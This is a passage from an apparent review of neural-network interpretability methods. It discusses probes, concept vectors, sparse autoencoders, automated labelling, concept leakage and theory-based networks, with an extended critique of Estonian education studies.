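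*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the representation can help a probe even when the tags are random, because a representation that identifies each word lets the probe look up that word's tag. The paper's own method got 74.5% of the random tags right and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help the model when inserted into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC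 gain of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

Even with a good control, a probe's score means little on its own. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes comparing it with a floor and a ceiling. Suppose one can predict pupils' test results with an R² of 0.55 without any information about motivation (the floor), and with an R² of 0.60 after inferring motivation as well as the data allow (the ceiling). If a probe reaches 0.60, only the 0.05 above the floor is evidence that the network has inferred motivation.

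### Concept vectors and specificity

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a concept vector. A simpler way to find one is to subtract averages:

$$v = \text{average activations with the concept} - \text{average activations without it}$$

If motivated pupils in the data also tend to come from richer families, this difference will contain some of both. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why a test of accuracy can miss the problem. Let T be 1 for motivated pupils and 0 for others, let N be 1 for pupils from rich families and 0 for others, and compare two scores:

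| Pupil | First score: T | Second score: T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated, rich | 1 | 1.5 |
| Motivated, not rich | 1 | 1 |
| Unmotivated, rich | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unmotivated, not rich | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every motivated pupil above every unmotivated one, so both have an AUROC of 1. But the second score also rises with family wealth.

Klein tested how much this matters with two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, Klein trained probes to predict whether a restaurant review praised or criticised the service. In the training data, the opinions of the food and the service agreed in 90% of reviews. Klein then measured how far the service score moved when people edited reviews to change only the opinion of the food. A shift of 1 equals the average difference in score between reviews that praise the service and reviews that criticise it. The table gives the range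 of shifts for Qwen2.5-7B among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

| What the probe should measure | What the edit changed | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | The person's gender | 0.09–0.42 |
| Negative product review | First-person words such as "I" and "my" | 0.11–0.22 |
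| Negative product review | Negations such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 |

Rewriting a review's comments about the food moved the "service" score more than halfway to the opposite opinion, even for the least sensitive of these probes. Choosing the most accurate probe does not solve this, because more accurate probes were more sensitive in some experiments and less sensitive in others.

The last two rows show the source of the problem. Negations naturally occur in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. When Klein selected training data in which each attribute agreed with the target in 90% of reviews, the probes depended at least as much on first-person words as on negations. A probe evidently picks up whatever correlates with the concept in its training data. When Klein trained probes on data without the correlation, most of the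 systematic effect disappeared, although some probes for restaurant service still shifted by up to 0.28.

Removing the direction associated with the unwanted attribute before training the probe also reduced the shift on the biographies, from 0.22 to 0.07, with practically no loss of AUROC. But this works only for attributes that somebody has thought of and labelled. The edits are another weak point, because Klein relied on two language models to confirm that an edit had changed nothing else, and their judgements agreed only poorly to moderately.

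One could first check a "motivation" unit in a school network by comparing pupils with the same motivation but different marks, gender or family background. If the unit's activation differs greatly between these pupils, the name is too narrow.

### Interventions on activations

Decodability and specificity describe what a variable responds to. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change it during a run. Three kinds of change are common:

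- Removal deletes the part of the activations that lies along the concept vector. If u is that vector scaled to length 1, the new activations are h − (h · u)u.
- Swapping runs the network on two cases and copies the variable's value from one run into the other.
- Steering adds a multiple of the vector, so the new activations are h + αu, where α sets the strength of the push.

Some constructs from linguistics have passed such tests. In the sentence "the players that the coach praises are tired", the verb "are" has to agree with "players", even though "coach" is closer. The words "that the coach praises" form a relative clause, and a model that recognises where the clause ends could use this to choose the verb. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that altered how the language model BERT represented relative clauses. The results suggest that BERT uses the boundaries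 of these clauses for agreement, in line with the rules of English.

People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have realised, which economists call the realisation effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that a linear readout of this construct worked in the language model Gemma, but steering along the corresponding direction did not control the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that a readable variable may not be a usable control, but weaker evidence that Gemma does not use the information, because the direction that best separates two conditions may only be correlated with the one that affects the answer.

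Other interventions can also mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem with one in brain research. Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing exaggerates the region's own contribution because it also disturbs other circuits. In language models, an intervention can instead understate a component's contribution. When researchers remove an attention head, which moves information between words, later components partly compensate for the loss.

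Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state in advance what a component does, where an intervention should have an effect, and what should stay the same. For a motivation unit, a researcher might predict that raising it improves the predicted exam result but leaves a separate unit for prior knowledge unchanged. A change in the exam result alone would not justify the name "motivation", because it would be consistent with many other names.

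### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors find only constructs that somebody already has labels for. To find unknown ones, researchers could inspect single units, but in large networks many units respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) explains that this happens because a network may need to represent more features than it has units.

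A layer with two units can represent three features, for example, if each feature has its own combination of values:

| Feature of the text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| About sport | 1 | 0 |
| In French | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Contains a date | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them. For a French text about sport, the values add up to 0.5 in unit 1 and 0.87 in unit 2, and one can still tell which two features are present. But if all three are present, the values cancel to zero, the same result as when none are. This arrangement, known as superposition, therefore works best when few features occur at once.

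A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a separate small network that takes a layer's activations x, turns them into a much longer list of values z, and tries to rebuild x from that list. Each entry in z belongs to one autoencoder unit, which has its own direction d in the original space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions multiplied by their values. Training minimises the average of

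$$\text{loss} = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises large values in z, so only a few units are active (nonzero) for any text. A larger λ gives fewer active units but a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest values in z.

An autoencoder can have few active units and a good reconstruction without having found most of the network's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations made by mixing 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more frequent than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost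 all of them frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, used with a similar method, found 3 out of 3,200. The choice of design therefore made a large difference, which the usual measure of reconstruction barely showed. Autoencoders are also most likely to miss constructs that matter only in rare cases.

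Sparse autoencoders also don't produce one definitive list of units to name. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of a language model with different random starting weights. With 131,000 units in each autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating the units as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which individual features varied between autoencoders but the larger subspaces they occupied were reproducible, so it may be safer to name a group of units than a single unit.

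### Automatic labels and untrained networks

In the networks that Towell and Shavlik built from a theory, the theory supplied the names. Townsend and colleagues looked at images and named the kernels themselves. This is impractical for an autoencoder with tens of thousands of units, so a language model usually chooses the labels and also checks them. Korznikov and colleagues used the following procedure:

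1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second copy of the model, along with 50 new passages that activate the unit and 50 that do not.
4. Ask which passages activate the unit. The share of correct answers is the label's score.

A variant called fuzzing marks individual words in the passages and has a language model predict, from the description, whether those words are the ones that activate the unit. Simulation, an older method that takes more compute, has a language model predict the unit's activations from the description and compares the predictions with the real activations.

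Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of scoring to networks that had learned nothing. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They also tested the models as they were before training. For each version, they trained autoencoders, drew 100 units from each, and scored the units' labels by fuzzing.

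For the largest model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a further control that replaced every occurrence of a word with fresh random noise. The random networks probably scored above chance because they still preserve a lot of information about which word they received. A unit that responds only to "papers" is easy to describe, but it can arise without training.

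Some labels can therefore be bad even when the average score is good. One unit in a random network had a label about people or entities with authority over something. The three passages that activated it most strongly were about the town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each unit. In trained networks, this variety increased in the later layers, and some units responded to many words that fitted one description. In random networks, units mostly responded to one or a few words across layers. Heap and colleagues therefore do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. Earlier studies had also found clear differences between trained and random networks for chess and for very small language models. So trained networks do contain something more abstract,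 but the average label score is a poor way to detect it.

Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They scored labels and also tested whether single units could identify concepts and whether swapping unit values could edit facts. In one edit, they copied values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeded if the model placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there.

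| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are less damaging than they look, because some of the "partly random" versions were less random than others. The version that did best at editing started with random directions and could adjust them as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. This limit leaves a lot of room for learning. In the main experiment, the space had 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction that moves to the limit can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it was originally orthogonal to.

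Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with completely fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62 at editing, so learning helped there. But in at least one setting they matched trained ones at finding concepts with a single unit, with both scoring 0.70. With more than 70,000 units to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs".

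### Comparison with simple probes

If autoencoder units are meaningful concepts, they should make good inputs for a probe, especially when there is little data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They built probes from the autoencoder units whose average activations differed most between the two answers, and compared these probes with five kinds of ordinary probe on the original activations.

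The autoencoder probes won on only 2.2% of the datasets. They did no better overall when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare, or when some training labels were wrong. Combining activations from all the words in a text raised their win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% after the researchers improved the ordinary probes in a similar way.

Defenders of autoencoders can point to some favourable results. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Gallifant and others in which autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes on safety-related data, although the ordinary probes used only a single word's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that a single autoencoder unit that responded to ungrammatical text was better than an ordinary probe at judging sentences the dataset had mislabelled, although all the methods had about the same accuracy overall.

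A more basic reply is that comparing probes misses the main purpose of autoencoders, which is to suggest concepts that nobody thought to label. A probe cannot do this because it needs labelled examples. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats its features as hypotheses to test with controlled interventions. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) report that some features in protein models match known concepts such as binding sites. The reply is a convincing reason to use autoencoders for exploration, but each suggested concept still needs its own test.

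### Evidence that a label is wrong

Kantamneni and colleagues give an example of a label that fits the original data but does not fit other data. One autoencoder unit was labelled "mentions of living rooms", and it identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the unit did not respond to the French phrase at all. "The English phrase 'living room'" would have been a better label.

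A label can also be wrong from the start. Another unit identified Italian places and concepts with an AUROC of 0.989, but a language model labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". The model was given only the passages that activated the unit most strongly, and these may have contained many Italian surnames. Passages that activated it less strongly, or passages chosen to mention Italian towns but no people, could have revealed the mistake.

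Both examples depend on finding cases where two possible names predict different activations. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same procedure for an imaginary intelligence test. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and finding similarities share a factor that reaction time and some other tasks do not. The researcher names the factor "manipulation of words", and the name gains support when people with low scores also have trouble expressing themselves and following complex instructions. Then a new test, in which people arrange blocks after instructions given entirely in mime, is found to depend strongly on the same factor. The purely verbal name no longer fits, although every earlier result had agreed with it.

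## Theoretical and data-driven interpretability

Theoretical interpretability explains a model's predictions in terms of latent constructs that a domain theory specified before training, whereas data-driven interpretability uses latent variables that researchers found in the trained model and then named.

| What the explanation refers to | When people choose the names | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Named units in a network built with KBANN | Before training | Theoretical |
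| Kernels of an image network | After training | Data-driven |
| Units of a sparse autoencoder | After training | Data-driven |
| Unlabelled units in a KBANN network | After training, if at all | Data-driven |

A linear probe for motivation falls between the two, because its name comes from a theory that played no part in training the network.

Researchers have not settled on terminology. Hooshyar and colleagues call their explanations of the Estonian pupils' results "theoretically grounded", and they use "data-driven" for networks without built-in knowledge, whatever form the explanation takes. Biologists call networks with built-in knowledge "visible", "knowledge-primed" or "biologically informed". *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* repeats an earlier review's remark that the terminology is "far from standardized".

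### Arguments for each kind

The case for theoretical interpretability has three premises. The first is that the people who use a prediction already think in the theory's constructs. A teacher can do more with "low motivation" than with "unit 17 is inactive". Shared vocabulary also lets people give information to the network. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells a model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, which would be hard to express by changing pixels. The second premise is that the units keep their intended meaning during training, and the third is that the trained weights therefore show how much each construct matters.

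The case for data-driven interpretability is that explanations limited to a theory's concepts can't reveal the concepts it lacks. Biologists often build neural networks from databases of pathways, which are groups of genes that work together. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) warns that such networks may overlook important genes simply because the databases don't assign them to a pathway. A missing concept may also go unnoticed because, as Towell and Shavlik expected, training can change an existing unit to represent it. The explanation then looks complete, although the unit's name is wrong.

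Adding unlabelled units to a theory-based network is a sensible compromise. In the programming game, two unlabelled units were enough for a high score, while the two named constructs were not. But someone still has to work out what such units represent, which brings the usual difficulties of naming a unit after training. An open vocabulary doesn't guarantee a discovery either, since sparse autoencoders can miss rare features and automatic labels can be wrong.

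Little direct evidence supports the premise about users. Hooshyar and colleagues leave an evaluation with teachers to future work. Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with law students suggests that familiar terms can persuade people even when they mislead. The other two premises are easier to test.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present, then predicts the answer from these estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "black wings" and "medium-sized", and the answer is the species. The training data include the correct value of every concept, whereas a KBANN network is trained without the correct value of "motivation" for any pupil. Named units should therefore be most likely to keep their meaning in concept bottleneck models.

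A unit can predict its concept perfectly and still carry other information. Suppose a model has one concept, "motivated", and 100 pupils fall into four groups of 25.

| Pupils | Correct value of "motivated" | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated, passed | 1 | 0.9 |
| Motivated, failed | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unmotivated, passed | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unmotivated, failed | 0 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model identifies every motivated pupil correctly. Motivation doesn't help to predict these exam results, because half of the motivated pupils passed and so did half of the others. But the second part of the model can get every result right by predicting "pass" for 0.9 and 0.4 and "fail" for 0.6 and 0.1. Researchers call this use of extra information in the estimates leakage. If a teacher replaces the estimates with the correct values, the extra information disappears and the model is right for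 only half the pupils.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much a concept unit reveals about the answer beyond what the concept itself reveals:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here c is the correct value of the concept, ĉ is the model's estimate and y is the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the correct value of "motivated" removes none of the uncertainty about the exam result and the estimate removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A similar score measures how much information the unit for one concept contains about other concepts.

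Parisini and colleagues then compared pairs of models that score almost the same on the usual measures. They replaced the estimated concept values with the correct ones, and the last column shows how far accuracy then fell short of that of a second part trained on correct values from the start.

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall with correct concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
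| Artificial table | Estimates are probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Artificial table | Estimates are unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes | More weight on learning concepts | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes | Less weight on learning concepts | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Solid shapes | More weight on learning concepts | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Solid shapes | Less weight on learning concepts | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

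Both models for solid shapes scored perfectly on the usual measures, but one became almost useless when given the correct concepts. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't show that a unit represents only the concept it is named after.

Leakage is more likely if training puts little weight on the concepts, if the estimates can express more than yes or no, or if the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list, so the model may encode it in the unit for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that unit could then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the tumour's aggressiveness.

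Training the two parts separately and rounding the estimates to yes or no prevents leakage, but it can make predictions much worse. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete in practice, so an accurate model needs a way to use other information. In one experiment, models had to recognise bird species using only 22 concepts. A model without leakage classified 47.6% of the photographs correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and its concept units were about as accurate as before.

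Espinosa Zarlenga trained this second model with an extra penalty for errors that it made after receiving the correct concepts. This penalty gave the model a reason to use the concept units as intended and to put everything else in the unlabelled units. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five units with the largest weights and compared the lists between models:

| Models compared | Average overlap of the five largest weights |
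|---|---|
| Two models without leakage, with different random starting weights | 4.45 of 5 |
| Model with unlabelled units and the penalty, and a model without leakage | 4.31 of 5 |
| Model with unlabelled units but no penalty, and a model without leakage | 2.01 of 5 |

This supports the premise that named units can keep their meaning if training encourages it. In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in an ordinary network and used the same penalty, without directly training the units to predict the concepts. The units still matched their assigned concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81.

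The overlap is weaker evidence of what the model depends on. The model with unlabelled units was about 26 percentage points more accurate (73.3% against 47.6%), but these units are seldom among the five largest weights. The improvement must come from many smaller weights or from information hidden in the concept units, and a list of the largest weights would show neither. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain the answer either if its concept list is incomplete. That is a good reason to prefer the more accurate model for recognising birds. For someone studying the concepts, the gap in accuracy may be more interesting, because it roughly indicates how much the vocabulary leaves out.

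### The Estonian study

Hooshyar and colleagues studied which aspects of self-regulated learning, the ability to manage one's own learning, predict later results in mathematics. In 2018, 453 third-graders from 33 schools took a computer-based assessment with questionnaires and short tasks, such as memorising 21 words, searching for one word among 243, and sorting pictures into groups. Four years later, in seventh grade, they took a national mathematics test. It had 31 tasks on factual and procedural knowledge, which the researchers call "factual knowledge", and 17 on conceptual knowledge.

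The researchers used KBANN to build a theory of five rules into a network. One rule connects the mathematics result to all four constructs, and each of the other four connects one construct to its indicators.

| Construct | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 6 | Autonomous motivation, growth mindset (the belief that ability can improve) |
| Cognition | 7 | Attention, number of words memorised |
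| Metacognition | 6 | Confidence in one's memory, opinion of memorisation strategies |
| Learnt knowledge | 3 | Understanding a text about memorisation, number of words memorised after reading it |

The network also had an unlabelled unit, head1, and received each pupil's gender, which is not part of any construct.

The networks had to classify pupils as high or low performers, and the researchers tried two definitions of "low". In the balanced data, low performers were the pupils below the mean, 205 of the 453 for factual knowledge. In the imbalanced data, they were roughly the lowest quarter, 125 pupils, so only 80 pupils changed category.

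The table compares the models on factual knowledge for pupils who weren't in the training data. AUC, also called AUROC, here measures how well a model ranks high performers above low performers, so guessing gives 50%. The last two columns show the share of low performers each model found.

| Model | AUC, balanced | AUC, imbalanced | Low performers found, balanced | Low performers found, imbalanced |
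|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 53% | 73% | 46% | 48% |
| Rule induction | 65% | 69% | 46% | 32% |
| Random forest | 67% | 78% | 56% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 70% | 75% | 54% | 32% |
| Bayesian network | 70% | 75% | 41% | 36% |
| Ordinary neural network | 64% | 76% | 66% | 32% |
| Network with the theory | 66% | 79% | 71% | 68% |

On the balanced data, the network with the theory had an AUC of 66%, lower than the 70% for logistic regression. On the imbalanced data, it had the highest AUC, 79%. Results were similar for conceptual knowledge, where the network had an AUC of 69% against 70% for logistic regression on the balanced data, and the highest AUC, 71%, on the imbalanced data.

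These differences in AUC, a one-point lead over the random forest and a four-point deficit on the balanced data, could easily be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test group of 91 pupils, including 25 low performers in the imbalanced version. With so few pupils, an AUC of 79% has a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

The difference in how many low performers the models identified looks more substantial. On the imbalanced data, the network with the theory identified 68% of them, probably 17 of the 25, while the next best model identified 12. That would matter to a school looking for pupils who need help. But every model used the same probability cut-off of 0.5. The random forest ranked pupils almost as well as the network with the theory, and with a different cut-off it would have identified more low performers but also produced more false alarms. The theory may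 have helped mainly by improving results at the standard cut-off.

Hooshyar and colleagues then read the importance of each construct for factual knowledge from the trained network:

| Rank among the four constructs | Balanced data | Imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learnt knowledge | Cognition |
| 2 | Metacognition | Learnt knowledge |
| 3 | Motivation | Motivation |
| 4 | Cognition | Metacognition |

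When only the definition of a low performer changed, cognition moved from last place to first and metacognition from second place to last. The pupils, their answers and the injected theory stayed the same.

Both rankings could be correct, because separating below-average pupils from the rest is a different task from identifying the lowest quarter. Poor attention in third grade, for example, might be common among the pupils with the greatest difficulties but make little difference near the average. In that case, a ranking of constructs is meaningful only for a particular cut-off, and one can't say in general that learnt knowledge matters more than cognition for mathematics.

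### Why construct weights can change

The order could also have changed because of how the networks were trained, even if the importance of the constructs stayed the same. Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, repeatedly trained a simulated network in which two named units received the same useful information. When the importance of one unit was high, that of the other tended to be low (correlation −0.79). The network could use either unit, and the random starting weights helped determine which one it used.

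The Estonian network had a similar overlap between cognition and head1. On the balanced data, head1 depended most on seven indicators, five of which also belong to cognition: attention, two measures of how pupils group things, the number of words memorised, and finding the important information in a text. Cognition may therefore have come last partly because head1 carried some of the same information. Fortelny and Bock largely solved the problem in their simulation with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any single unit. Hooshyar and colleagues also used dropout, so their weights may be more stable than those of the simulated network trained without it.

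Training a network repeatedly would show how stable the importance scores of its hidden units are. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, did this for P-NET, which uses genetic data from 1,013 patients to predict whether prostate cancer has spread. Its hidden units represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. They trained it 50 times with different starting weights. The networks predicted about equally well, and many units kept similar importance scores, but in two of the six layers the unit that ranked first in the published network was typically second. In another model, DTox, the correlation between the scores from two training runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so the importance of units could be almost completely reversed from one run to the next.

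Importance scores also depend on how the units are connected. Esser-Skala and Fortelny randomly shuffled the patients' outcomes to remove any real link with the patients' data, then retrained P-NET. The new scores still correlated with the original scores at 0.48, because well-connected units tend to score highly whatever the data. They recommend subtracting these new scores from the original ones. Of the 25 similar models they reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly, and only one had been compared with networks trained on shuffled outcomes.

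Connections alone can't explain the reversal in the Estonian study, since both networks started from the same theory. Learnt knowledge also came first on the balanced data despite having only three indicators of its own. Random variation between training runs could still explain the reversal. Ruling this out would require training many networks for each cut-off and checking whether the difference in order persists.

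The constructs may also have changed meaning, because training can strengthen the weak links that KBANN adds to the theory. On the balanced data, the unit for learnt knowledge came to depend considerably on growth mindset, on whether pupils chose to continue a calculation task, and on how highly they valued rehearsal for memorising. Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that motivation and metacognition contribute to what pupils learn. This is plausible, but a unit that combines these indicators may no longer represent learnt knowledge alone. If so, its large weight partly reflects the importance of motivation and metacognition.

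The name that Hooshyar and colleagues gave head1 after training, "thinking level and information processing", is similarly uncertain. It describes most of the strongest inputs on the balanced data, but on the imbalanced data, gender was also among the strongest inputs for conceptual knowledge. Hooshyar and colleagues mention "individual differences" there, which is vague enough to include gender, but a reader who saw only the original name would hardly expect gender to be an input. The researchers also call head1 a significant contributor to mathematics learning, although it had the smallest weight of the five units on the balanced data.

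The weights are therefore weak evidence about which constructs matter for learning mathematics. They describe only one trained network, and even in that network a large weight does not necessarily have a large effect on the predictions. Switching the construct units on and off in tests on real pupils' data would show which constructs the network depends on.

### Mastery rules with learnable weights

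*Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a more specific theory into Responsible-DKT, a deep knowledge tracing (DKT) network. The network goes through a pupil's answers in order and predicts whether the next one will be correct. The data are 21,471 answers by Estonian sixth-graders on a mathematics platform.

Two of the injected rules concern mastery. The "mastered" rule becomes active after two correct answers in a row on the same skill or exercise, and the "not mastered" rule becomes active after three incorrect answers. Each rule adds evidence to the prediction with a weight learned in training, which can shrink towards zero if the rule doesn't help. A third component averages what the network has recorded about the pupil's earlier attempts at the same skill or exercise.

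The researchers compared this network with an ordinary one and with a version of Responsible-DKT without the rules. The table shows the AUC for some of the conditions.

| Training data used | Answers per pupil | Ordinary network | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up to 10 | 73% | 56% | 80% |
| 10% | Up to 475 | 76% | 77% | 88% |
| 100% | Up to 10 | 75% | 78% | 86% |
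| 100% | Up to 475 | 80% | 78% | 89% |

The improvement is large and appears in every condition, but it may come from the averaging rather than the mastery rules. The version without rules predicted from the neural components alone, so it seems to have lacked the averaging too. A version with the averaging but without the mastery rules would show how much each contributes.

Hooshyar and colleagues also used activation and gradient to measure the importance of the rules on short sequences of answers. Activation is how strongly a rule contributes when it applies, and the gradient is how sensitive the prediction error is to a small change in the rule's value.

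| Component | Average activation | Average gradient | Times used | Gradient × times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier attempts | 1.99 | 0.0008 | 284 | 0.23 |
| Mastered | 1.67 | 0.0004 | 219 | 0.09 |
| Not mastered | 1.86 | 0.0016 | 49 | 0.08 |

They conclude from the gradients that repeated errors affect the network's updates more than repeated successes do. This is true for a single use of each rule. But the "mastered" rule applied more than four times as often, so the products in the last column, which the study does not report, are practically equal.

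A large gradient may also mean that the network predicted badly. With the standard error measure used here, and for a rule that feeds directly into the output,

$$\text{gradient} = (\text{predicted probability} - \text{correct answer}) \times \text{weight of the rule}$$

where the correct answer is 1 or 0. Suppose two rules both have a weight of 2. If one applies when the network predicts 0.9 and the pupil answers correctly, its gradient is −0.2. If the other applies when the network predicts 0.6 and the pupil answers incorrectly, its gradient is 1.2. The second gradient is six times as large, although the rules have the same weight. Pupils with several errors may simply be harder to predict.

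One could find out which rule matters more by switching each rule off in the trained network and counting how many predictions change. This would be easier in Responsible-DKT than in most networks because its rules are explicit parts of the model.

### Extracted rules compared with SHAP and LIME

Supporters of theoretical interpretability often contrast it with feature attribution. *Problems with SHAP and LIME in Interpretable AI for Education* (Hooshyar and Yang, 2024) compares knowledge extracted from trained networks with the output of four widely used explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. Hooshyar and colleagues report that the comparison revealed major inconsistencies in the methods' reliability and fidelity.

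Such a comparison treats the extracted rules as the standard, so its reliability depends on how accurately they reproduce the network's behavior. Even perfectly accurate rules can differ from SHAP scores without either being wrong, because SHAP scores each input separately, while rules state combinations of inputs. A disagreement is worth testing by changing the inputs and checking which explanation correctly predicts the network's response.

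This would help in the Estonian study. According to SHAP, gender was the most important input for the ordinary network, and boys were more likely to be classed as high performers in factual knowledge. Hooshyar and colleagues suggest that the limitations of SHAP may partly explain why this result differs from the explanations of other models. But logistic regression, whose explanation came from the model itself rather than SHAP, also gave gender a large weight, so the ordinary network may really have relied on gender. Switching each pupil's recorded gender and counting how many predictions change would test this, and would also show whether the network with the theory avoids the problem.

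### The circularity objection

If researchers build a theory into a network and then extract rules that resemble the theory, the resemblance is partly a result of the design. The Estonian network's designers gave it units for motivation, cognition, metacognition and learnt knowledge, and the links from the matching indicators started with large weights. The training procedure was also meant to ensure that "weights and biases remained aligned with predefined symbolic rules".

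Hooshyar and colleagues nevertheless count two results in the network's favour. It uses a more "integrated set of factors" than the other models, and cognitive indicators have strong links to its cognition unit. Both results would be likely even if the theory were wrong.

Responsible-DKT has a milder form of the problem. Hooshyar and colleagues report that its predictions moved in the wrong direction, such as rising when the pupil answered incorrectly, less often than the ordinary network's. With the longest sequences, this happened in 36% of cases for Responsible-DKT and 44% for the ordinary network. The mastery rules exist to prevent such movements, so the improvement shows that the rules work as intended, but it is not independent evidence for the theory of learning behind them.

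Training can remove rules that came from a theory. Towell and Shavlik's promoter network lost its rules about conformation, and in the programming game, training removed the rule that concepts and skills together lead to a high score. When Towell and Shavlik deliberately damaged a correct theory, training usually repaired it on an easy artificial problem but often failed on a harder one. A theory can therefore survive training because the data support it or because training failed to change it.

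Accuracy on new cases is also less vulnerable to the objection, because building in a theory doesn't guarantee good predictions. But better predictions don't prove the theory is right, because building it in also removes or weakens many of the network's links, which can reduce overfitting even if the remaining links are the wrong ones.

### Wrong and shuffled theories

The most direct way to settle the matter is to inject a wrong theory and see what changes. In the Estonian study, one could keep groups of seven, six, six and three indicators but assign the 22 indicators to them at random. Training many such networks would answer two questions:

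- Does the real theory lead to better predictions than the shuffled ones? If not, the way it groups the indicators doesn't help with prediction.
- Do the indicators in a shuffled "cognition" group also end up with strong links to the cognition unit? If they do, strong links in the real network say little about cognition.

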